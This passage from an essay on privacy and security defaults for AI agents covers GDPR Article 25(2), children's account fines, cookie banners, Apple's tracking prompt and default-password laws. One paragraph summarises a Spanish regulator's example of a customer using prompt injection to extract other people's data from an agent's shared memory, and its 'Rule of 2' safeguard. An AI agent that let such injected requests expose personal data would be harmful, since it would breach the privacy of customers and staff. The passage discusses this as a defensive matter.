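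### Where agent providers resemble banks

Willis's conditions largely apply to agent providers too. Providers can benefit when people opt out of a restrictive default, and they can reach those people even more easily than banks could. Banks had to pay people to make calls, so they concentrated on frequent overdrafters, but an agent can ask every user for wider access at almost no cost. The choice can also be confusing, as it was for Matt Robb, and users often have weak preferences about how long access lasts.

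Banks made money directly from customers' mistakes, and the customers who paid the most had the most to lose by opting in. An agent provider, by contrast, usually earns nothing when its agent leaks an address or pays a fraudulent bill, and it may lose the customer. It therefore has some reason to control risky actions even while it encourages people to connect more services. That reason is weaker for a provider that earns commission on purchases or uses personal data to sell advertising.

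Users also have better reasons than bank customers to change the default, because an agent's default can block a whole task, whereas a declined card payment is often just an inconvenience. If most users connected their mailboxes, that alone would not show that the provider had manipulated them. A regulator would have to check whether they understood how much access they had granted, and for how long.

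Finally, regulators can cap overdraft fees and banks can refund them, but neither is possible for private data that an agent has already read. The closest equivalent to the credit card cap would be a limit on how providers may use the data their agents collect, which would give providers less reason to persuade users to share more than a task needs.

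## Privacy by default in European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the European Union in May 2018, already requires companies to protect personal data by default. This duty limits how they may use the data they collect, even before a user changes any setting. It applies to every "controller", meaning any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A company that runs an AI agent for consumers will often be a controller.

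### What Article 25(2) requires

Article 25(2) of the GDPR requires a controller to ensure that, by default, it processes only the personal data "necessary for each specific purpose". Processing means almost anything one can do with data, from collecting it to deleting it. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national privacy regulators, interprets this duty in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). It says a controller must decide on its purposes in advance, then choose settings that allow only what those purposes strictly require.

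Much therefore depends on how the controller describes its purpose. An agent meant to claim one airline refund needs the booking and the airline's messages, but if its purpose is to be a personal assistant, the provider can argue that it needs ten years of mail. The GDPR requires purposes to be specified and explicit, which should rule out the vaguest descriptions. However, the Board wrote its guidelines before there were agents whose purpose changes with every request.

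Article 25(2) applies the necessity test to the amount of data collected, the extent of its processing, how long the controller stores it and who can access it. Amount includes the type and detail of the data, so an agent that needs a flight date should not collect a scan of the passport. On extent, the Board warns that needing data for one operation does not justify every other operation on it. An agent that searches a mailbox for a booking may not also use the mail to work out what its owner likes to buy. Controllers must delete or anonymise data they no longer need, and their systems should do this routinely. Controllers must also limit which of their staff can access the data.

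The last sentence forbids controllers from making personal data accessible to "an indefinite number of natural persons" unless the individual has intervened. This rule mainly concerns publication on the open internet. It would not have helped Matt Robb, because Muse gave his address to one buyer, but the general limit on access might have.

Article 25 of the GDPR doesn't prescribe any particular setting, so regulators can apply it to AI agents without a new law. The European Data Protection Board judges measures by whether they work. It lets controllers consider cost when choosing between effective measures, but not as a reason to do nothing. Because the article is this flexible, a company may not learn whether its default was lawful until a regulator has investigated it.

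Article 25 applies to controllers, and the Board says it does not directly address companies that merely produce software. An employer that installs an agent should therefore check it and switch off any function that has no legal basis or doesn't fit the employer's purposes, even if the maker shipped it switched on. But the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activity, so someone who installs the same agent for purely personal use has no such duty. If the agent runs entirely on that person's computer, its maker may not be a controller either, in which case Article 25 would apply to no one.

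### Children's accounts on Instagram and TikTok

The two best-known enforcement cases under Article 25(2) involve social media accounts that were public by default. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) handled both because the companies run their European services from Dublin.

The Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2022) describes how Instagram made the profiles and posts of users as young as 13 public by default. People without an Instagram account could see some of this content on the web. Users could also switch to a "business account", which showed them how often people saw their posts and where their followers lived. Until September 2019, anyone who switched had to publish an email address or phone number, so children who wanted this information had to give strangers a way to contact them.

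In February 2019 the data scientist David Stier told Facebook (now Meta) that he had examined more than 18,000 public accounts that seemed to belong to people in the EU. He estimated that the code of the profile pages exposed phone numbers for more than 1,000 of them and email addresses for more than 4,000. He listed 22 affected users who appeared to be under 18.

The Data Protection Commission (2022) fined Meta €405 million for breaching Article 25(2), the broader duty to design products with data protection in mind, and several other articles. The finding on accounts that were public by default follows closely from the text of the law, since a child who opened an account and changed nothing was publishing to an indefinite number of people. But the default accounted for only part of the fine. The largest share, €170 million, was for failing to give children clear information, according to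 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

A year later, the Data Protection Commission (2023) fined TikTok €345 million over settings it had used between July and December 2020. Children's accounts were again public by default, and the largest share of the fine, €180 million, was again for unclear information. For example, according to the IAPP's *Key points of the DPC's GDPR decision on TikTok and children's data*, TikTok told children that "everyone" or "anyone" could see their account, without making clear whether this meant all TikTok users or the whole internet.

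Berlin's regulator objected that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had overlooked how TikTok presented privacy choices to children, and the European Data Protection Board agreed. In *Following EDPB Decision, TikTok ordered to eliminate unfair design practices concerning children* (2023), the Board criticised two pop-ups. The registration pop-up steered children towards a "Skip" button that left the account public. The video-posting pop-up gave "Post Now" more prominence than "Cancel", and children had to press "Cancel" before they could look for the privacy settings. The Board treated these designs as a breach of the GDPR's principle of fairness, separate from the default itself. European regulators can therefore act against a firm that manipulates people's choices about a default, which American regulators found hard to do with overdraft marketing.

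The fines came too late to cause the main changes. TikTok made the accounts of 13- to 15-year-olds private by default in January 2021, and Instagram did the same for new users under 16 that July. Investigations or pressure from other governments may have contributed to these changes. A child who had joined TikTok at 15 during the period the DPC examined was an adult by the time it fined the company.

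Meta and TikTok both challenged their fines in court. Echo Live's *Meta Ireland looks to quash €405m Instagram fine over children's privacy* reported Meta's case in the Irish High Court, and The Star's *TikTok fights back over €345mil teen privacy fine in EU* (2023) reported TikTok's cases in Ireland and the EU's General Court. In *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), the EU's highest court held that companies can challenge the Board's binding decisions directly. In *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions*, the lawyers Healy and Hunt (2026) expect other pending challenges to go ahead as a result. The judgment decided only the right to sue, not what Article 25(2) requires.

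TikTok now says that accounts for all under-18s are private by default. This has not satisfied the European Commission, which enforces a separate law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Commission spokesman complained that children aged 13 to 15 could "easily" make their accounts public. The European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) proposes that when children make their accounts public, their posts should still be visible by default only to people they have accepted. Users aged 16 and 17 could choose a wider audience on TikTok, but could never make their posts visible outside it.

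These findings are preliminary, and TikTok can contest them, but they show a regulator examining what users get when they change a default setting, as well as the default itself. An equivalent rule for AI agents would prevent a single "always allow" from granting all access at once, and would prohibit a few kinds of access entirely.

### The UK Children's Code

Britain kept the GDPR's main rules when it left the EU, and its Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explained how they apply to children in the Age Appropriate Design Code (usually called the Children's Code). Companies had until September 2021 to comply. The code covers online services that children are likely to use, and its 15 standards are much more specific than Article 25(2). Settings must be "high privacy" by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default. Location tracking and profiling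 must generally be off by default, and companies must not nudge children into weakening their privacy protections.

The code also covers how long a change lasts. If a child makes their location visible to others, the setting must return to "off" at the end of each session. For other settings, the ICO says companies should generally let children choose between a permanent change and one that ends with the session. If Robb's permission had worked this way, it would have expired before a buyer asked for his address.

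In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, Wood (2024) counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. The number peaked at 42 in 2021, around the time the code took effect. The timing suggests that the code had an effect, but the Irish investigations were also under way and American legislators were criticising the same companies. The count also gives a minor new menu the same weight as a private default for millions of children, and it cannot show whether fewer strangers contacted them.

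Compliance with the code was incomplete. In 2024, the ICO reviewed 34 social media and video-sharing services and called on 11 to improve their protection of children. The services' shortcomings included default privacy and location settings, which are the easiest part of the code for an outsider to check.

### What happened with consent banners

Adults have mostly experienced privacy by default through cookie banners. A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires websites to get consent before they store or read information on a visitor's device, unless the service strictly needs it. The GDPR sets the standard for that consent. Together, the two laws require no tracking by default, though websites may ask visitors to allow it. Lauren Willis had predicted that firms would defeat such a default by controlling how they asked.

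*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested how the design of consent banners affected visitors' choices, using three field experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. The banners varied in position, choices and wording. Visitors were more likely to respond to a banner at the lower left of the screen. They agreed to tracking more often when they had only a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighted buttons and pre-ticked boxes had a large effect on their choices. The researchers believed the GDPR required websites to leave boxes unticked and ask about each purpose. They concluded that if websites did this, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to tracking by other companies.

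Most visitors want to read the page and have little interest in the banner, so that figure doesn't mean that 99.9% of people object to tracking. Their indifference counts as refusal when the boxes start unticked and as consent when the "accept" button is bright, so neither result shows much about what they would choose if they thought about it.

In practice, websites chose designs that produced consent. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined 680 of the most popular UK websites, all using consent banners from one of the five leading suppliers. They checked whether consent required a clear action, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether all optional boxes started unticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three conditions. About half had no button to reject everything.

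The same researchers then tested common designs on 40 people as they browsed. Removing the reject button from the banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but each person saw many banners, and the result agrees with the German experiment.

Regulators eventually focused on cookie banners that lacked a "reject all" button. At the start of 2022, France's data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. Google added the button in Europe within months. The legal default stayed the same, but keeping it by refusing cookies no longer took more effort than accepting them.

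Repeated consent requests remained a problem, because a visitor who refuses on one site must refuse again on the next. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Websites would have to let people refuse with one click, and could not ask again for the same purpose for six months. People could also set a preference once in their browser, and most websites would have to obey it. News publishers and other media services would be exempt because they depend heavily on advertising. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

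An agent provider can ask for access even more often than a website can, since it may have a reason to ask during every task. A six-month ban on repeating a refused request would be too broad for agents, because a user may soon need to grant access they previously refused. But the ban could sensibly apply to requests for permanent access.

### The costs of the GDPR

Economists have found that the GDPR was expensive, although they have mostly studied the law as a whole. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, they calculate that in the long run the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers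 by about a third. They didn't put a value on the privacy people gained.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from privacy by default. The requirement took effect in May 2018, on the same day as rules on record-keeping, security, users' access to their data and contracts with suppliers, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Changing a default would have been a small part of the work of complying, and a hobbyist with a rarely used app might have withdrawn it rather than work out whether any of the rules applied.

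In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked how more than 27,000 leading websites used suppliers of advertising, audience measurement and similar tools. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites tended to drop small suppliers and keep large ones, especially Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but the GDPR's effect persisted among advertising suppliers.

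This study gives some evidence on defaults, because the researchers found that consent requests did not explain the rise in concentration. A likelier explanation is that websites worried about liability and thought large suppliers were safer. A rule that made companies legally responsible for every outside service their agents used could also increase concentration, whether or not it set a default.

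Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) give the closest estimate of the losses from opt-in consent itself in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*. They used data from a company that tracks visitors for online travel firms. After the GDPR took effect, the number of consumers the company could observe fell by 12.5%. It could follow the remaining consumers for longer, and advertisers valued them more, which made up for some of the loss. Aridor, Che and Salz think people who used to delete their cookies to avoid tracking were now refusing consent, which left cleaner data about everyone else.

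A 12.5% fall in one industry is far smaller than the loss of a third of all apps, though the two figures measure different things. Most consent banners at the time were also designed to get a "yes", so a default that firms couldn't undermine would probably have harmed them more. Apple's tracking prompt allows a cleaner test because it changed one default without the rest of the GDPR.

### What the rules mean for agents

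Some AI features in Gmail have different defaults in different countries. Google uses the name "smart features" for functions that draw on the content of people's mail, such as suggested text, automatic sorting and parts of its Gemini assistant. In late 2025, Google's help pages listed them as off by default in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan. They were on by default elsewhere, including in the United States. The GDPR cannot be the whole explanation, since it isn't domestic law in Japan, but Google evidently found it practical to run one product with two defaults.

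The drawback of the restrictive version is that a European who only wants their mail sorted into tabs has to turn on several other features as well, because Google controls many functions with a few broad switches. Like Instagram's business accounts, this ties a useful feature to access it may not need. If Google offered separate switches, more people could turn on only the features they want and keep most of the default settings.

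Some regulators have begun to explain what existing law requires of agents. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), is among the most detailed explanations. Britain's ICO had already published a similar analysis, according to Inside Privacy. The AEPD says organisations should design an agent to collect only the data strictly necessary for the work it supports. It singles out "default memory", in which an agent keeps whatever it comes across in case it becomes useful.

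The guide illustrates the danger with a customer service agent that stores every case in one shared memory. A customer could use prompt injection to extract details about other customers or staff. The organisation may have had good reason to collect each piece of information, but the agent made it accessible to people who did not need it. The remedies the AEPD lists include separate memories for separate uses, strict time limits on storage, and the option of switching memory off.

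The AEPD also recommends a "Rule of 2", adapted from browser security, as a minimum safeguard. An agent should do at most two of three things: handle uncontrolled content, have access to sensitive information, and take automatic actions. For example, the AEPD says organisations should not allow an agent that automatically answers email from anyone and can search its owner's files. The organisation could make this agent acceptable by having a person supervise the replies, letting in only content it can trust, or removing access to the sensitive files.

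The rule resembles Simon Willison's lethal trifecta but is broader, because it includes automatic actions that send nothing out, such as altering the agent's own memory. It also covers a risk that Article 25(2) can miss. An agent that answers a company's mail may need all three elements, so each would pass a necessity test even though the combination is dangerous. A regulator would therefore also have to restrict combinations of access.

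Human supervision is the easiest of the three remedies to add, but approval fatigue probably makes it the weakest. The AEPD seems aware of this, since its list of threats includes over-reliance on automated results and shifting all responsibility to the user or a human supervisor.

The guide is advice to organisations on following the GDPR and does not cover agents used at home. A company whose staff use an agent for customers' mail therefore has fairly detailed instructions, while a person who connects the same agent to a family mailbox depends on the provider's defaults. The provider may still have duties under Article 25(2) if it is a controller, but no regulator has yet examined how that duty applies to a consumer agent as thoroughly as in the Instagram and TikTok cases.

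## Apple's tracking prompt and its effect on competitors

In April 2021 Apple changed one default on the iPhone so that apps need the owner's permission before they can identify the phone to advertisers. Previously, apps could do this unless the owner had turned it off. No law required the change. But Apple also sells advertising, and it did not ask its own users for permission in the same way.

### How the prompt works

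The setting controls the Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA), a random code that the phone gives to apps. Every app on a phone receives the same code, so an advertising company can recognise one person across a game, a shopping app and a news app. Apple introduced the code in 2012 with an opt-out setting that most people did not change.

*Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026) describes the system that replaced it. An app that wants the code must trigger a standard prompt asking whether it may track the user's activity across other companies' apps and websites. The developer can add a short explanation, and the user chooses "Allow" or "Ask App Not to Track". Under the original rules, the app could ask only once. If the user refuses or never sees the prompt, the app receives a string of zeros instead of the code. Users can also turn off a setting to stop all apps from asking.

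Apple's rules prohibit some of the tactics that banks used to sell overdraft cover. Apps may not reward people for agreeing to tracking or withhold features from those who refuse. An app needs permission to access the IDFA, to combine its data with other companies' data for targeted advertising or for measuring whether adverts work, and to pass data to brokers.

Apple's definition of tracking excludes a company's use of data from its own services. Apple therefore does not show the prompt for personalised adverts in its App Store, News and Stocks apps. It did not ask permission for these adverts until September 2021, when it introduced a separate "Personalized Ads" prompt.

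### How many people agree

Early reports put the opt-in rate for tracking at 11% to 15%, while the measurement firm Adjust reported an average of 38% for the first quarter of 2026. Attitudes may have changed, but such figures can also differ because some count all users and others count only those who saw the prompt.

Suppose 100 people install an app, and 40 of them have turned off all tracking requests. The app asks the other 60, and 21 agree. The agreement rate is 35% among people asked but 21% among all users. A firm can also get a higher figure by counting only certain kinds of app, or only apps that show their own screen explaining the reason for the request before Apple's prompt appears.

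The share of all users whom apps can track is the better measure of the default's effect. Rijo cites an estimate by Kraft and colleagues that this share fell from 72.6% to 17.9% among American users. The drop of almost 55 percentage points is about twice the average effect in the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues.

Inertia explains only part of this, since many people saw the prompt and actively refused. Apple's control over the question probably matters more. Unlike the banks, app developers could ask only once and had only a sentence or two to make their case. Apple's prompt is therefore good evidence that a restrictive default can last even when many firms want people to change it, provided those firms don't control the process for changing it. It is weaker evidence of what users want, because Apple chose wording that made agreement sound unattractive.

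### Tracking that continued by other means

In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) compared two versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from the UK App Store, one from before the new rules and one from after. They examined each app's code, then ran the app on a real iPhone for 30 seconds and recorded what it sent. Excluding apps that failed to install or run properly left 1,685 pairs.

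Apple's block on the IDFA worked as promised, but the apps contained about as much tracking software as before. The median app still had three tracking libraries (ready-made code from advertising and analytics companies), and the share of apps with at least one rose slightly, from 86.4% to 87.5%.

Many apps still collected device details that can help identify a phone. Combining enough of these details to recognise a particular phone is called fingerprinting, and Apple forbids it however the user answers the tracking prompt. Kollnig and colleagues nevertheless found apps that used a company's servers to compute a shared identifier from such details.

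The study has limits. A library in an app's code may be inactive, and running an app for 30 seconds without touching the screen will miss some of what it does. The researchers also downloaded the newer versions in October 2021, only six months after the change, when developers and Apple were still adjusting. They think the new rules did make business harder for smaller data brokers.

Apple's phones block access to the advertising identifier (IDFA) by returning zeros in its place, but the ban on fingerprinting depends on Apple catching developers who break it. The same difference would matter for AI agents. Software can block an agent's connection to a mailbox if the user refuses access. But if the user grants access only for finding a booking, it is much harder to check that the provider doesn't use the mail for something else.

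### What the change cost small sellers

Small online shops rely heavily on adverts targeted at likely buyers. Meta, for example, can learn which people buy after seeing an advert and show it to similar people, but this requires data from the shops' own websites and apps. Apple's tracking prompt cut off much of that data.

Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, measured the prompt's effects by comparing firms that had depended heavily on Meta's adverts with firms that had depended on them less. Their 2024 working paper used advertising data from more than 4,200 online retailers. Click-through rates fell by 37% for the type of Meta advert that relied most on purchase data. Firms moved some of their spending to Google, but revenue at the more dependent firms still fell by an estimated 8% to 40% relative to the less dependent firms,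 depending on the method. Smaller firms bore most of the loss.

Even the low end would be serious for a small business. But the figures compare one group of firms with another, so they don't show how much the whole economy lost. If a shop that relied on Meta lost a customer to a shop that didn't, the difference between the groups would include both the first shop's loss and the second shop's gain, even though total sales hadn't changed. The study also doesn't estimate the value of the privacy that users gained.

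Few free apps seem to have started charging because of Apple's change, although this was another widely expected harm. A four-year study by the economist Reinhold Kesler, which PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) summarises, used apps in Google's store as a comparison group. It found that the change raised the likelihood that an app charged an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points, or about seven apps in 10,000.

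### The competition cases

Publishers and advertisers complained to competition authorities in several European countries. France's Autorité de la concurrence decided first, in March 2025, and fined Apple €150 million for abusing its dominant position between April 2021 and July 2023. In *Targeted advertising*, the authority accepts that Apple may protect users more than the law requires and sees no problem with the prompt's aim. It objects to the way Apple applied the prompt, which it finds "neither necessary for nor proportionate with" the goal of protecting personal data.

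The authority gave three main reasons. First, Apple's prompt did not meet the requirements for valid consent under French privacy law, so publishers still had to show their own consent banner and users faced two requests for the same thing. Second, users had to agree twice to allow tracking but refuse only once to stop it. Third, Apple at first did not ask users of its own apps for consent, and later asked them only once.

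Asking twice can reduce agreement considerably. If 60% of people accepted each request, and the two answers were unrelated, only 36% would accept both. In practice, someone who accepts the first is more likely to accept the second, so the loss would be smaller, but anyone who taps the wrong button or loses patience counts as refusing.

France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, supported this part of the case. It advised that small changes would let Apple's prompt also collect legally valid consent without weakening the protection. Like the CNIL's earlier fines over cookie banners, the competition decision pushes companies towards making accepting and refusing tracking equally easy.

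The French authority left Apple to decide how to comply, according to Capital Brief's *Apple hit with 150m fine over tracking system*. Apple appealed. *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency* reports that in April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to exclude the associations that brought the complaint, but had not yet decided whether the fine was justified. Tsai (2025) noted in an update to *Europe vs. App Tracking Transparency* that a Paris judge had declined to suspend the prompt in France in January 2026.

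Italy reached a similar conclusion in December 2025, when the Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple €98.6 million, mainly because developers had to ask users for consent twice for the same purpose. It found that Apple could have given users the same protection by letting developers obtain consent in one step. Law firm Portolano's summary, *Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse*, adds that the lighter rules for Apple's own services let it collect more valuable data than other developers could. Apple said it would appeal, according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (2025).

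Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took the preliminary view that Apple's prompt for other companies steered people towards refusing, while the prompt for Apple's own adverts steered them towards agreeing. The first showed a warning hand and used the word "tracking", whereas the second used the phrase "personalised advertising". Tsai (2026), in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, quotes the writer Nick Heer, who points out that the button to refuse was at the top when another company asked and at the bottom when Apple did.

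The German case ended in August 2026 without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law. Apple made seven-year binding commitments, which an independent trustee will monitor. It agreed to remove the hand and the word "tracking", to align the two prompts more closely, and to let publishers combine its prompt with their own consent request. Publishers will also have up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data. The advertising and media associations that had complained wanted more. ZAW's *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach* (2026), from the German advertising federation, says the commitments "fall short".

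The changes have since spread beyond Germany. Rijo (2026) reports in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* that apps in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania must use the new prompt, while developers elsewhere in the EU may choose it. The buttons now read "Allow" and "Reject". Apps across the EU may ask again a year after the user's last answer, unless the user has turned off all such requests. Apple released the software with the new prompt on 26 October 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it affects agreement rates.

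### Apple's reply

Apple has consistently denied favouring itself. *iOS 27.2 lets developers use an alternative App Tracking Transparency prompt* (Mendes, 2026) reports that Apple says it follows the same strict privacy rules as other developers. Apple argues that it does not engage in tracking as the prompt defines it, because its adverts use only data from its own services and never the IDFA.

In October 2025 Apple warned that it might have to withdraw its tracking prompt in Europe. Apple complained that regulators were considering complex solutions that would undermine the prompt, according to MacRumors' *Apple Warns App Tracking Transparency Could Be Disabled in Europe* (2025).

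This defence is partly convincing. Many people would object more to an unfamiliar company tracking them across apps than to a shop remembering what they bought there. Germany's privacy regulators also viewed the prompt favourably, partly because some publishers don't fully comply with privacy law. A second check by the phone is useful if apps ignore the first.

But Apple's definition of tracking suits a company with a large store of its own data. A small news app has data only on what its readers do in that app, so it must buy or combine data to sell personalised adverts, while Apple can draw on the App Store and its many other services. Kollnig and colleagues also found that Apple software present in about 82% of the newer apps sent Apple data on which adverts people had clicked. Apple did not deny that it might use this data for advertising, but said it would target only groups of at least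 5,000 people.

Apple also had a financial reason to make advertising less attractive, because it often takes a commission when users pay for an app but generally gets nothing when an app earns money from adverts. None of this proves that Apple designed the prompt to hurt competitors, but regulators did not need to prove intent, because their cases concerned the rules' effects and whether privacy required them.

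### Separating protection from advantage

A company that sets a restrictive default for its competitors can both protect users and raise those competitors' costs. Unlike the banks, Apple had a reason to keep users on the restrictive setting when rivals asked to track them, and to relax it for itself. High refusal rates can't show whether Apple meant to protect users or hurt rivals, since either motive would produce them.

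A better test is to ask, for each feature of the prompt that burdened rivals, whether users would be less safe without it.

| Feature | Other companies | Apple's own adverts | German commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Permission needed to combine data across companies | No permission until September 2021, then a separate prompt | Separate prompts remain |
| Wording | "Tracking", with a warning hand | "Personalised advertising" | Closer wording, no hand |
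| Order of buttons | Refusal at the top | Refusal at the bottom | More closely aligned |
| Number of requests | Usually two | One | Publishers may combine them |

The number of requests is the clearest case. The CNIL thought that one well-designed request could protect people as well as two, so the second mostly added a burden. The wording is harder to judge. The word "tracking" may have discouraged people, but it fairly describes what many of these companies do, and "personalised advertising" makes the same activity sound harmless. Using the same words in both prompts removes Apple's advantage whichever term it picks, but does not settle how blunt a warning should be.

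Applying the same rule to everyone is harder, because a rule against combining data from different companies would require little change from Apple. Requiring permission for any personalised advert, whatever the source of the data, would burden Apple and its rivals more equally. But it would ignore the difference in privacy between using one company's own data and combining data from several. The German settlement left Apple's definition of tracking in place and dealt mainly with how the prompts looked and fitted together.

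The remedies may also weaken the default. Publishers now have several hundred words to persuade users and can ask again every year, which gives them some of the advantages that banks had. The Bundeskartellamt says it did not intend to raise agreement rates and that publishers must accept whatever rates result. If agreement rises sharply, it will be hard to tell whether people are better informed or publishers have become more persuasive.

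Apple is in a similar position with AI agents. It controls the settings that limit what agents can read on a Mac, and it makes its own assistant, Siri AI. Tsai (2026) notes in *iOS 27.2 and iPadOS 27.2* that the update with the new European prompt also brought Siri AI to more languages. Suppose Meta's agent Muse had to show a warning before reading each set of messages, while Siri needed only one general consent during setup. The warning might well prevent some leaks, but it would also send users to Siri, even if Siri were no safer.

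Different treatment could still be justified. An assistant that keeps messages on the phone poses less risk than one that sends them to a company's servers, and a regulator could allow it a lighter prompt. The rule would have to depend on where the data goes, so that a rival that also kept data on the phone could use the lighter prompt too. If a law required restrictive defaults but left each platform to write the prompts, it would need to cover the platform's own agent as well. Otherwise the platform could cite the law to justify burdening competitors.

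## Default passwords and secure settings required by law

Manufacturers of cheap cameras, routers and video recorders used to give every unit of a model the same username and password, such as "admin" and "123456". Buyers could change them, but many never did. In 2016 criminals used these passwords to take over hundreds of thousands of devices, and several governments have since banned shared default passwords. This is probably the simplest legal requirement for secure default settings.

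### How shared passwords spread Mirai

The 2016 attacks used malware called Mirai. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructs how it spread. An infected device tried random internet addresses until it found another device that accepted remote logins. The infected device then tried ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a list of 62. If one worked, it sent the address and login to the attackers' server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then began searching too. Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and controlled 200,000 to 300,000 for much of September 2016.

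The attackers used these devices to flood other people's computers with traffic. In October they hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. The owners of the cameras and routers had little reason to act, because most of the harm fell on others and a hijacked device usually kept working. The case for a mandated default is therefore stronger here than for most agent settings, because someone whose agent pays a fraudulent bill has a reason to change the setting afterwards.

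Mirai also spread through a flaw in router software that a better password would not have fixed. It briefly reached 600,000 devices in late November, after one version began exploiting that flaw. Antonakakis and colleagues therefore call random passwords only "a first step" and also recommend that devices refuse most connections from the internet by default.

### The laws in California and Britain

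The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) took effect in January 2020. It requires manufacturers of connected devices sold in the state to include "reasonable" security features that suit the device and the information it handles. That general duty is vague, but the law gives two specific ways to meet it for devices that people can log in to from outside the local network. The manufacturer can give each unit its own password or have the device require the user to create a new login before first use.

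California's law applies to companies that make devices or have them made. It imposes no duty on app stores or on companies that only buy finished devices and put their brand on them. Device makers have no duty under the law for unrelated software that a user adds later. Only the state's attorney general and local government lawyers can enforce it. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *California passes new connected device cybersecurity law* notes that the law names no specific penalties.

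In Britain, *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), in force since April 2024, requires passwords to be unique to each product or defined by the user. Manufacturers cannot simply number the passwords ("password1", "password2") or derive them from serial numbers without proper encryption. The rule applies once a device has left its factory state, so a new device may start with a shared password if the owner has to replace it during setup.

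Importers and retailers have duties too, including acting when they learn that a product doesn't comply. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues. The rules cover smartphones but exempt most laptops and desktop computers.

The British rules restrict only the passwords that manufacturers set. The password on the label is therefore a default for the owner, who can change it to one as weak as "password".

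Australia's standards closely follow the British ones. They took effect in March 2026, according to MinterEllison's *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices*. Schneier argues in *The UK Bans Default Passwords* that such rules benefit people everywhere, and manufacturers do have little reason to keep a less secure version for other countries.

### Compliance and effect

Manufacturers found the password rule easy to follow. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey for Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), covered 33 manufacturers shortly before the rules took effect. Of these, 17 already complied for all their products, and most of the rest expected to comply in time. They were more worried about unsold stock, because the rules also applied to products already in warehouses and shops. The compliance rate among all manufacturers was probably lower, because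 the researchers had identified 394 of them and some refused to take part for fear of admitting that they didn't comply.

Nobody has published a good measure of compliance since then. The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), assessed more than 100 products in 2025/26 but did not report how many passed. Its list of enforcement actions from October 2025 to March 2026 contains none under these rules. That could mean most companies comply, or that OPSS prefers to persuade those that don't. *Regulation nation?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, describes OPSS's approach so far as "proportionate and pragmatic".

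Some evidence suggests that shared passwords have become less common. Van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026), in *Am I Just Dumb?*, bought six bestselling smart devices in the Netherlands, including a camera, a printer and a smart plug. They found no password shared between units. The printer had a manufacturer's PIN, but it was unique to that unit. The password laws may have contributed, but so did the shift to controlling many devices through an online account instead of logging in to the device itself.

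The same study shows how relying on government advice instead can fail. The researchers asked 28 people to follow official advice to change default passwords, each on three of the devices. Only one of the 84 attempts reached a password on the device itself. Another 50 reached the password for the owner's online account, and in 49 of these the participant wrongly concluded that they had followed the advice. Participants tended to blame themselves for their difficulties. Advice to "check your agent's permissions" could fail in the same way, because a user may change a related setting and believe the problem is solved.

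Botnets, networks of hijacked devices like Mirai's, have persisted despite the laws. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes successors that still try default passwords but also exploit exposed services and outdated software. In July 2026, Censys found more than 500,000 internet addresses still running Boa, a web server whose developers abandoned it in 2005. Owners usually can't replace such software themselves. Rules for new products also don't cover old routers or devices sold where no such law applies. The evidence suggests that a password law can remove one known weakness from new products at low cost, but nobody has shown how many attacks it prevents.

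### Microsoft's block on macros

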